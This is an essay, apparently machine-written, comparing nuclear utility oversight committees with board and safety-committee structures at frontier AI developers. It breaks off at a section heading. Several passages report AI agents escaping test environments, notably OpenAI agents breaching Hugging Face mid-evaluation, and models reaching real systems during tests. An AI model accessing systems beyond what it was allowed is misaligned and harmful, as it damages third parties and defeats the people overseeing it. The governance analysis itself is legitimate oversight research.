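# US Nuclear Utility Oversight as a Model for the Boards of Frontier AI Companies

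## How US nuclear plants and AI companies are overseen

Company committees, industry reviewers and a federal regulator oversee the ninety-odd commercial power reactors in the United States. The utility that holds the federal licence to operate a reactor, known as the licensee, is legally responsible for the reactor's safety and employs many of the people who check its work. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have much newer and less extensive checks. In September 2026, five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, committing themselves to internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors. Utilities have had rough equivalents of all four for decades, so nuclear power is a natural place to study how such a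 system works and how it fails.

### The layers at a reactor

Oversight begins in the control room, where each operator holds a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses and inspects reactors and can order them to shut down. Candidates must pass a written exam and an operating test, and the licence does not carry over to another plant. The crew works within the technical specifications, the part of the reactor's own licence that sets operating limits and what the crew must do after a breach. These rules leave little room for judgment. For example, if an emergency diesel generator fails, the crew at many plants has 72 hours to repair it, after which they must shut the reactor down, without needing head office to agree first. The shift supervisor has stop authority, which is a recognised power to halt an activity.

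The plant's senior managers also form an onsite review committee. It reviews problems and proposed changes to procedures and equipment before the plant manager decides what to do. Much of its material comes from the corrective action program, in which workers log problems, staff rank them by importance and someone tracks each repair. Few people know the plant better than the committee's members, but they answer to the manager whose decisions they review, and they have their own budgets and schedules to keep.

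The nuclear oversight department is further removed from plant management. Its auditors and quality-assurance staff work for the utility but not for the plant manager, and federal rules require that they have enough freedom from cost and schedule pressure to report what they find. The offsite review committee, which many utilities call a nuclear safety review board, is further removed still. It is a standing group of senior experts, some from outside the company (a retired executive from another utility is typical), who visit from time to time, read the audits, talk to staff and give the utility's top nuclear executives an independent opinion of the plant. Many utilities also have a board nuclear committee, a few directors who oversee nuclear safety and performance for the full board.

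Two permanent outside bodies oversee US nuclear utilities. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect and rate one another's plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has legal authority over the utilities and keeps its own inspectors at every site. After a serious failure, the NRC may also require a company to pay for an independent monitor, an outside team that checks whether the company has actually made the reforms it promised.

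Much of this system grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny blamed people and institutions, including the NRC, more than equipment. The utilities founded INPO within the year, and the NRC tightened its rules on operator training and control-room staffing. The utility at Three Mile Island had review committees on and off the site before the accident, so the number of committees is a poor measure of a plant's safety. Operators at a similar reactor in Ohio had dealt with the same kind of stuck valve in 1977, but the lesson never reached the crew in Pennsylvania.

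### From training to release

The danger from a reactor begins at a clear moment, when operators load the fuel and start it up, but an AI model has no such moment. In the first stage of training, many thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's numerical settings over weeks or months until it predicts text and other data well. The model then trains on tasks such as fixing software, and scoring programs reward it for success. By this stage it often works as an agent, taking many steps on its own and using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Staff run tests throughout. Then, usually before any customer sees the model, the company's engineers begin using it to write code and run experiments, including some that feed into the next model.

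Release is the last step and often happens in stages. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to a few trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks. In June 2026 it added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June provided for a federal review of the strongest models before release. That review is voluntary (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

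AI developers use safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Staff measure, for example, how much a model would help someone break into computer networks, and compare the result with a threshold in the policy. If the model exceeds the threshold, the company commits to certain protections before going further. A reactor's technical specifications also tie a measured condition to a required response, but a utility needs the NRC's approval to loosen them, while an AI developer writes its own framework, judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the threshold.

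At AI companies, management normally decides whether to release a model. The testers write up their results, senior staff make a recommendation, and the chief executive or other executives decide. Directors may be able to step in. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, can halt a release. At nuclear utilities, managers rather than directors also decide whether to restart a reactor after refuelling, but they do so under a licence and with a federal inspector on site.

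### Why boards became an issue in 2026

Developers had built their safety frameworks largely around release, but in 2026 problems arose earlier, during testing. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached real systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links these incidents to the Accord. In the most alarming one, in July, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the middle of an evaluation. The evaluation, which should have found the danger, caused the breach, with no customer involved and no release decision before it.

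The July breach makes it harder to defend leaving test setup to engineers and their managers without involving directors, as most companies would. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach, when its executives wanted testing to go faster. If the report is right, staff had warned the company, and the people who could have acted had a commercial reason not to. A commentary in the National Law Review gives much the same reason for involving directors, whose job is to oversee management, because a company may have enormous financial incentives to deploy a model quickly even when testing has found unresolved risks.

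By September some heads of AI companies were themselves calling for slower development, most insistently Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On 29 September Trump brought a group of them to the White House.

### The White House Accord

They left with a one-page document titled the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and also the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord at length and lists the people who signed it with Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta.

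The opening principle is that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and in a way that earns trust. The signatories then accept what they call four layers of controls and audits:

- Each company will run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment meaning, roughly, whether a model does what its makers intend) during training and deployment. The areas listed are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and there is a further promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
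- It will empower an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that someone fixes any problems.
- It will partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether those same controls work.
- It will designate an independent committee of its board to oversee and receive reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and to make sure that the company fixes what they find.

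The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they consider the steps critical whether or not anyone requires them.

The promise about hacking looks very much like a response to the summer's incidents, and covering training is a real improvement over a policy that applies only at release. The status of internal use is unclear, because a company could fairly count its own engineers' use of a new model as deployment, or could say that deployment means release to customers.

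Most of this has a recognisable partner at a nuclear utility.

| Commitment in the Accord | Closest nuclear layer | Where the likeness gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Licensed operators working to technical specifications | Each company sets its own limits, and nobody needs a licence to run a model |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Nuclear oversight department | No federal rule shields the team from cost and schedule pressure |
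| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Offsite review committee, and INPO in part | Each company chooses its own auditor, and no common rating exists |
| Independent board committee | Board nuclear committee | The text has no procedure for bad findings and no stop authority |
| Regular meetings on standards | INPO, faintly | The companies do not inspect one another |

The table has no separate row for the onsite review committee, although the senior staff who advise on a release do a similar job without any accord. It has no row for the NRC because the Accord includes no similar body.

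Some of the resemblance is coincidence. The signatories did not need the nuclear industry's example to arrive at this structure. According to the *National Law Review* commentary, many ordinary corporate compliance programmes follow the same sequence, from management controls through internal and independent testing to the board. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the administration's AI task force. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, he too drew on finance, citing the way financial regulators developed risk models with the industry.

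That origin affects what an outside reviewer looks for. The Accord's auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A reactor's offsite review committee assesses more broadly whether the plant is safe, and can tell the utility that its controls are designed to do the wrong thing. A developer that set lax thresholds and enforced them perfectly could get a clean report from the auditor and a very bad one from such a committee.

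Signing the Accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties, government certification or technical standard for the audits, and it names no agency to supervise compliance. As the *National Law Review* commentary points out, the text leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be of the company paying for the audit, what methods to use and whether the results will be made public. The Accord also does not specify what directors must do when an auditor brings them a serious problem. Some of these gaps are to be expected in a one-page document. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), still saw a shift from the voluntary government scrutiny of models that Trump had ordered in June to what he now called self-policing.

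The government has stayed involved since then. On 4 October Trump announced Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and El Cronista noted that nothing published gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and had 120 days to do its work. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk, with model control and accountability as one of three subjects. On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for safety controls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which still described the Accord as nonbinding.

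CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines (the White House now lists SpaceX where the Accord had xAI). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The order is odd because the auditors arrive up to a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, and a committee that meets on the deadline may have little to review beyond the fact that the standards exist. Still, outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, and the Accord itself had no such dates.

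### Earlier uses of the nuclear comparison

People have compared AI with nuclear technology for years, mostly with weapons in mind. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them by problem: the early years of a transformative technology, security and strategy between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the works on domestic regulation deal with anything like the layers of oversight at a power plant.

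The weapons and treaty literature is about who may possess a dangerous technology and how rival states can trust one another's promises about it. The most popular model in it is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, proposed an international body along those lines in 2023. Three years later, Brockman signed an Accord that has no inspectors. Hatz reports heavy criticism of the IAEA model. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is much harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about AI's risks.

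Reactor safety is a different problem, so the two comparisons should be judged separately. Everyone knows where the reactor is and that the utility may lawfully run it. The doubt is about whether the utility runs it well, and one country's law can deal with that. The objections about hidden programmes and verification between rivals therefore mostly don't apply. A defender of the reactor comparison still has to answer the objections about speed and about disagreement over the hazards.

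Hatz describes the works on domestic regulation as a relatively new group that treats the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as potential blueprints. Their main lesson is to act before harm occurs. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues want developers to show in advance that certain risks fall below a preset limit, a basic principle of modern reactor regulation. Several of the works call for one outside oversight body with a clear mandate. Trout looks to nuclear liability law, which channels responsibility for an accident to the plant's operator and requires insurance. Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. Stein and colleagues would let private auditors handle governance and security audits under public oversight, and would have public bodies take a direct part in the evaluations that matter most for safety. The Accord gives private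 auditors a similar role, but without public oversight or direct participation by public bodies.

Hatz replies to the sceptics that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, since we learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a fair point, and it suits this comparison because nuclear plants have a licensing regulator and AI companies do not. She also calls the domestic-regulation group "quite optimistic", though some of that optimism seems to rest on the assumption that a government would build the regulator. As Hatz summarises them, these works cover agencies at length and safety culture inside companies to some extent, but do not discuss boards of directors.

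## The board's own safety committee

The White House Accord leaves each company to decide what its board committee will do. Nuclear utilities usually set out their committees' duties in a charter that the full board adopts and the company publishes. The charters of Constellation, Duke Energy and PSEG give a fair picture of the industry. Constellation runs the largest reactor fleet in the country, Duke Energy runs plants in North and South Carolina, and PSEG runs the Salem and Hope Creek reactors in New Jersey.

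### What utility directors do

The committees are small and meet about once a quarter. Constellation's *Nuclear Oversight Committee Charter* (2025) requires at least three directors and four meetings a year, at least two of which should take place at a nuclear plant. Duke Energy's *Operations and Nuclear Oversight Committee Charter* (2023) requires only two members and at least four meetings a year, alternating between the plants and head office. PSEG's *Nuclear Generation Operations Oversight Committee Charter* (2018) required three to six members and only three meetings a year, but it barred the company's officers and employees from serving. The Constellation and Duke charters have no such rule.

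Constellation's directors visit plants to get to know the managers, speak directly to station staff and see the work and the state of the plant for themselves. In a day, a director may well find out whether the engineers think anyone listens to them, though she will not find a cracked pipe they have missed. She can compare what they tell her with the presentation she saw that morning. The visits are also meant to keep directors up to date on very unlikely but disastrous risks, which are easy to lose sight of at a company whose reactors have run well for years.

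Between visits, the committee relies on reports. Every month, Constellation's senior managers send the committee the trends in each plant's main performance indicators, and it monitors how the plants compare with the rest of the industry. Managers must tell it promptly about any significant incident. It also reviews the results of major NRC and INPO inspections, audit findings, management's response to those findings, and whether the promised fixes are going ahead. At every regular meeting, Duke's directors hear about significant events and any significant reports from oversight groups.

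Much of the committees' information comes from people who do not answer to the plant managers. Constellation's committee receives all the minutes and reports of the company's offsite review committees and meets their chairman or members from time to time. It also receives reports from the nuclear oversight department and meets its staff. Duke's committee meets the NRC, INPO and the company's own review board. A chief nuclear officer would struggle to keep a problem from directors if any of these groups had noticed it.

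PSEG went further. Its committee picked a representative, who could not be an employee, to chair a review board of senior managers and outside experts. The board gave the chief nuclear officer detailed assessments of the plants. The representative reported to the directors in person and met with them regularly without management present. This gave the directors someone who knew the plants well and whose career did not depend on the company.

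None of the three charters guarantees the head of the nuclear oversight department a private session of this kind, though all three allow one. PSEG's committee met in executive session at every meeting unless it chose not to, and Duke's can ask anyone to leave. A regularly scheduled session would be better, because asking to meet the directors privately signals a problem, and an auditor may put off asking.

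Constellation's committee can also hire and dismiss independent advisers without asking management or the full board. It alone approves their fees, which the company must pay. Duke's committee has the same sole authority over outside lawyers and experts. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group (CENG), which once ran several of Constellation's plants, had a permanent committee of outside advisers. According to the CENG Independent Nuclear Advisory Committee's *2014 Annual Report* (2014), a 2009 agreement created the committee and required it to report to the company's board at least once a year.

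### Who sits on the committees

The charters do not require any member to know about reactors, but utilities recruit people who do, and they draw heavily on the US Navy, which has run reactors in its ships since the 1950s. John Richardson, a retired admiral who once headed the Navy's reactor programme, leads Constellation's committee, according to Fintool's *John Richardson*, a digest of company filings. Kirkland Donald, who held the Navy job before him, is a director of Entergy, which runs reactors mostly in the South, and has served on its nuclear committee, according to Fintool's *Kirkland H. Donald*. Frank Caldwell, who held the job after Richardson, has joined the same committee, as Entergy announced when it elected him to the board. The three men ran the Navy's reactors in turn from 2004 to 2024.

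Some directors come from the nuclear industry. Duke Energy appointed William Webster, who had run plant evaluations at INPO, to its board in 2016 (Duke Energy, 2016). Constellation's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) lists Dhiaa Jamil as a new director with a background in nuclear energy. Others are generalists. Constellation's committee includes Nneka Rimmer, who ran the flavours business of the spice company McCormick, according to Fintool's *Nneka Rimmer*. Duke's committee includes Caroline Dorsa, a retired finance chief of PSEG, according to Duke Energy's list of directors.

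Mixing experts with other directors makes sense. A committee of retired admirals could easily share the same blind spots, and a former finance chief may be the first to see that a budget cut is about to cause a safety problem. But two experts among five directors may end up doing most of the questioning while the others follow their lead.

Utilities have also been giving these committees broader responsibilities. By 2024 PSEG had moved nuclear oversight to an Industrial Operations Committee, which met four times that year and also handled large construction projects, crisis management and computer security, according to Fintool's *Scott Stephenson*. Entergy broadened its committee's responsibilities in October 2024, and Duke's committee covers non-nuclear power plants too. Four meetings a year leave little time to oversee reactors, and considerably less when directors must also review other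 operations.

### Advice without stop authority

Despite their access, these committees' role is to advise and question. Duke's charter describes the role as "one of review, observation and comment" that does not change management's authority. Constellation's committee "advises and assists" the board. It can act for the full board when the board delegates authority to it, but its nineteen listed duties do not include stopping a reactor.

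Public utilities divide authority between board and management in much the same way. Under NPPD's *Board Policy* (2020), the rules of a state-owned utility in Nebraska, a committee has no authority over staff, and the chief executive does not need a committee's approval before acting. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, the full board decides the largest questions. Under TVA's *Commitment To Nuclear Safety*, a policy from 2013 or earlier, the board acts on proposals to build, license or stop operating a plant after the chief executive makes a recommendation. These proposals concern whether TVA should have a nuclear plant at a site at all, while routine repairs would not need a board meeting.

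A board committee can have more influence than its charter gives it. When PSEG hired a new executive to turn around its Salem and Hope Creek plants, he told the NRC that he had a free hand within limits, which included "oversight and direction" from the board's nuclear committee. Direction goes beyond comment, and a manager whose plants are in trouble will probably treat a strong suggestion from directors as an order, because they help decide whether he keeps his job.

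Utilities have good reasons not to give the committee formal stop authority. The shift supervisor and the NRC can already order a reactor shut down, and the technical specifications can require it. A committee that meets four times a year is poorly suited to making that decision. Stop authority would also make it less clear who is responsible, because managers could start to treat the committee's silence as permission. Directors who had voted to keep a plant running would find it harder to criticise the decision at the next meeting.

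### The powers of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) got its present form through a negotiation with two state governments. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later built a commercial arm under it. In 2025 it wanted to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. State attorneys general supervise charities, so California's and Delaware's could object, and they used this to bargain. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

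The main terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025). Delaware announced nearly the same terms a day later. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The SSC is a committee of the foundation, not of the company, and has four powers or protections that no utility committee has in the same form.

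The company's directors and the members of the SSC may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most human work) benefits all of humanity. Duke's committee, by contrast, oversees both nuclear safety and financial performance, and a utility director may weigh one against the other.

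The chair of the SSC sits on the foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post throughout. He can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security.

The committee also has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a separate contract between the foundation and the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds and the company has met every requirement in its Preparedness Framework. A utility that has met its technical specifications, by contrast, is generally entitled to keep running even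 if its nuclear committee objects.

It is less clear how early in a model's life the committee can step in. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", which ought to include training and testing. But the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release, and the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation. The approval right may well cover a decision to run a dangerous test, but that depends on how the contract defines a safety and security action. OpenAI had to give the contract to the California attorney general but not to the public, so a company lawyer could argue that the committee has no say over an ordinary training run, and outsiders could not check that claim against the text.

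The arrangement is fairly hard to undo. Both sides must consent in writing to end the memorandum, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the state has no right to veto the change. The foundation controls the company only as long as it keeps its special stock, which the foundation's board can decide to give up.

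### Two delays and no known staff

Kolter gave the best public evidence of how the committee has used these powers when he testified in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that many other times its requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused a delay. He said nobody had pushed back.

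This shows that the committee does more than receive presentations. The evidence is still thin, because nobody has published which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. "Sort of formally" is an odd way to describe the use of a contractual power, and may mean that the company agreed before the committee had to insist. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the requests caused the company little inconvenience. A case where the committee refused a release just before a competitor's launch would be much more informative.

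Not For Private Gain's main complaint is a lack of capacity for oversight. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that anyone at the foundation oversees the company full time. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive in early September. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the foundation "a grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The campaign rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause requiring the company to supply staff and resources.

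The SSC may have staff even though there is no public evidence of them. Utility directors also work part-time, and their charters do not give them a permanent staff either. But Constellation's directors can rely on an audit department, review boards with outside members and two inspecting bodies, all of which write reports whether or not the directors ask for them. If the SSC has nothing similar, its members have to think of the right questions themselves and trust the company's answers. A handful of staff who could read test results and talk to engineers would matter more to the SSC than to a utility committee.

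OpenAI could fix this without new negotiations. The memorandum entitles the foundation to reasonable access to the company's employees, research and models, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. But in early September 2026, all of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Every other member of the SSC was therefore a director of the company the committee oversees. When OpenAI gave the committee its present form in September 2024, those members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

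Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Quora's chatbot service, for example, is a big customer. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, also run companies that buy OpenAI's products. Such ties make it especially important that directors follow the rule to think only of the mission, though they do not make anyone dishonest. The memorandum's remedy is yearly training on directors' duties, taught partly by the company's own compliance officer.

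The memorandum also required the foundation to have a second director who is not on the company's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. Neither of the July appointments counted, since both men joined both boards. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, was appointed in September. He understands the technical material better than almost any director in the industry and has spent years thinking about how AI systems could deceive the people who test them. His appointment meets the requirement only if he serves on the foundation's board and not the company's.

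OpenAI's first annual public report fell due at about the same time. The memorandum requires the report to show the company's progress toward its mission, but not to cover the SSC. Not For Private Gain asked for much more, including when and how the committee had used its authority, what resources it has, how the company tells it about incidents, and whether its rights would survive a stock market listing. The campaign also noticed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, did not mention the committee's power to stop a release that the framework's thresholds would allow. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to update the framework. Until an update mentions that power, employees will not learn about it from the framework.

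### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but the company is more unusual in how its directors are chosen. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave the trust a special class of shares, Class T. These shares have no investment value, but they let the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trust started with five trustees, whose backgrounds were in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

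Press accounts differ on how many directors the trust controls, partly because the number was designed to grow. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors made up a majority by the time Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in 2026.

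The most authoritative account is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus the company filed on 26 October 2026 for its planned Nasdaq listing. The trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who will together hold a majority of the authorised seats on the board. "Generally" means that there are exceptions. Authorised seats include empty ones, so a trust that was slow to fill a vacancy could lose its majority of sitting directors even though Class T seats remained a majority of the authorised seats.

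Just before the listing, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders will receive a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of every director outside Class T. The trust has no vote on those matters. Outside investors will therefore be unable to elect any director without the founders' agreement. Anthropic will also be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some of the usual requirements for independent directors.

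Under the 2023 plan, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew as the trust gained seats. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard for an experimental arrangement, but it also let investors remove the check on them if enough of them agreed. If a similar rule applies after the listing and the founders' share counts towards the majority, no such majority could form without the founders. The trust would then be safer from outside investors but more dependent on the goodwill of the founders, whom it is supposed to watch.

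The trust does not have an SSC-style power over releases. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could replace directors, and a new majority could instruct or dismiss the chief executive. That is a strong threat, but it is slow and would be hard to use in the days before a launch. Anthropic's directors also work to a looser standard than OpenAI's, who are not supposed to consider money at all in safety decisions. As directors of a public benefit corporation, Anthropic's must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The safeguard is that disinterested trustees choose most of the directors.

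### How the committees compare

No charity controls Google, Meta or xAI, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to bargain over their boards. These companies have nothing like the SSC or the trust, and their founders hold most of the power. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have about half at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Alphabet and Meta have audit committees of independent directors that oversee risk in general as well as the accounts. The board committees the Accord promises will matter more at these three companies than at OpenAI, which already has a more powerful committee.

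| Body | Expertise | Independence | Staff and advisers | Information rights | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility nuclear committees | Often a former head of the Navy's reactors, with generalists; the charters do not require it | Varies; PSEG's 2018 charter barred officers and employees | Part-time directors who can hire outside advisers | Regular indicators, notice of events, audit and inspection results, plant visits | None |
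| OpenAI's SSC | Chair is a machine-learning professor; other members have had security, legal and business backgrounds | Chair is not on the company's board; in early September 2026 all other members were | Right to reasonable company resources; no public evidence of dedicated staff | Chair sees what the company's directors see | Can halt a release, even within risk thresholds |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | AI safety, national security, public policy, social enterprise | Trustees have no financial stake | Unclear | Unclear | None directly; elects and removes a majority of directors |
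| Boards of Google, Meta and xAI | General business and technology | Founders hold about half the votes or more | Unclear | Unclear | No published power specific to models |

The AI companies' safety overseers have more formal power than the utilities' do. No utility lets a committee of directors overrule management on whether to run a reactor, or tells its directors to ignore profit when they discuss safety. None of the three utilities lets financially disinterested outsiders choose most of the board, as Anthropic does. But a utility committee doesn't need as much power, because others can stop the plant. OpenAI's committee is the only body outside the company's management with a standing, recognised right to stop a release, so copying Duke's charter word for word would make OpenAI less safe.

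Utility boards get much better information than the SSC. The SSC's chair has a right to what the company's board receives, but he won't learn of a problem that way if managers don't tell the board about it. Constellation's directors see reports that management did not write. They also get the same indicators every month, so they can spot a slow decline and compare their plants with other companies'. An AI developer could produce similar indicators, such as monthly figures for how often models got around their restrictions in testing, how long staff took to notice, and how many known security faults were still open. Comparing these with competitors' figures would be harder because the companies have no common measures.

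The plant visits have no obvious equivalent at an AI company, because there is little to see in a data centre. But a director could spend a day with the staff who run dangerous-capability tests, without their managers present, and ask what they would do with another month. Kolter and Christiano could follow the answers in detail. Most directors of AI companies could not, but most of Duke's directors visit plants even though they could not inspect a reactor.

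The published charter is the easiest feature to copy. Anyone can look up what Constellation's directors are supposed to receive and ask at the annual meeting whether they received it. The SSC's authority comes from a resolution the board passed in September 2024 and from a contract with the company. Neither document is public, so outsiders know about the committee mainly from what two attorneys general chose to summarise.

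## Standing review groups between management and the board

Standing review groups inside the company write many of the reports that reach utility directors without passing through plant management. From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, most reactors' licences included the rules for these groups, so a utility could not drop a group or loosen its membership requirements without the NRC's approval.

### The committees in the old licences

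The NRC wrote a template of technical specifications for each make of reactor and left gaps for utilities to fill in. As the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications for Westinghouse Pressurized Water Reactors* (1981) explains, the agency issued each finished version as an appendix to the operating licence. Most of it concerned equipment, but a chapter on administrative controls covered who had to be on shift, what the plant had to report, and which committees reviewed its decisions. It required two committees, on roughly these terms:

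| | Onsite review committee | Offsite review committee |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Advise the plant manager before he decides | Give a senior company officer an independent view |
| Members | Heads of plant departments, such as operations, maintenance and radiation protection | Specialists in reactor operations, nuclear engineering, chemistry, metallurgy, instruments, radiation safety, mechanical and electrical engineering, and quality assurance |
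| Quorum | The chair and about four members | The chair and about four members, of whom only a minority may have line responsibility for the reactor |
| Meetings | At least monthly | At least quarterly in the first year of operation, then at least every six months |

A person with line responsibility is someone in the chain of managers who run the reactor. Because the limit applied to the quorum, it covered the people attending each meeting as well as the full membership. A utility could not appoint several outsiders, schedule a meeting when they were away, and have plant managers approve their own work. The template also limited the number of stand-ins who could vote at a meeting, usually to two.

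The industry had its own standard for the same committees, ANSI N18.7, which called for at least five members, with no more than a minority from the plant's operating organisation. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012), work on the standard began in 1969, before the federal government had formal quality assurance rules for reactor operation. The NRC later accepted the 1976 edition as an adequate basis for a utility's quality assurance programme. Many reactors therefore had the same committee rules in both the licence and a standard that the utility had promised to follow. This overlap later became an argument for taking the rules out of the licence.

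At Millstone 3, a reactor in Connecticut, the NRC licence in force in 1994 required the offsite committee to review every event the plant had to report, every violation significant for nuclear safety, and any sign of an unexpected weakness in the plant's design or operation. The committee also reviewed proposed changes to the licence and read the onsite committee's minutes, which could show whether the plant's managers were asking one another hard questions.

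The committee also supervised audits, so it could check what it read. Millstone's auditors examined compliance with the technical specifications and staff training at least once a year, and checked at least every six months whether the plant had fixed known deficiencies. Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose operators had dealt with a stuck valve in 1977, had a longer list. Under the licence terms on file with the NRC in 1985, its auditors also covered the emergency and security plans every year and the quality assurance programme every two years, and an outside fire consultant inspected the plant at least every three years. Both committees could order an audit of anything else they considered appropriate. This power matters because a fixed list tends to reflect past accidents, and experienced reviewers may be worried about something else.

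Neither committee could shut the reactor down. The plant manager could overrule the onsite committee, but the standard wording required written notice of the disagreement to a senior executive and the offsite committee within 24 hours. The offsite committee reported to and advised a company officer, usually the executive in charge of nuclear power. The template that the NRC (1978) published also required the utility to keep records of both committees' meetings for the life of the licence, so an inspector could look up years later who had raised a problem and what the company had done about it.

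These committees still exist, but each company now has more freedom to shape its own. Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, describes its Nuclear Safety Review Board as an independent body that reviews safety culture, significant events, proposed design changes and the handling of known problems, and reports directly to senior executives. In 2026 the company listed three members: Michael Rencheck, a former chief executive of the Canadian nuclear operator Bruce Power; Edward Callan, who once ran nuclear oversight at Exelon; and Joel Gebbie, a former chief nuclear officer of American Electric Power. They have spent their careers running plants, so a manager would find it hard to mislead them about an outage schedule. None is listed as a specialist in metallurgy or chemistry, fields that the old template named.

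### Auditors and engineers

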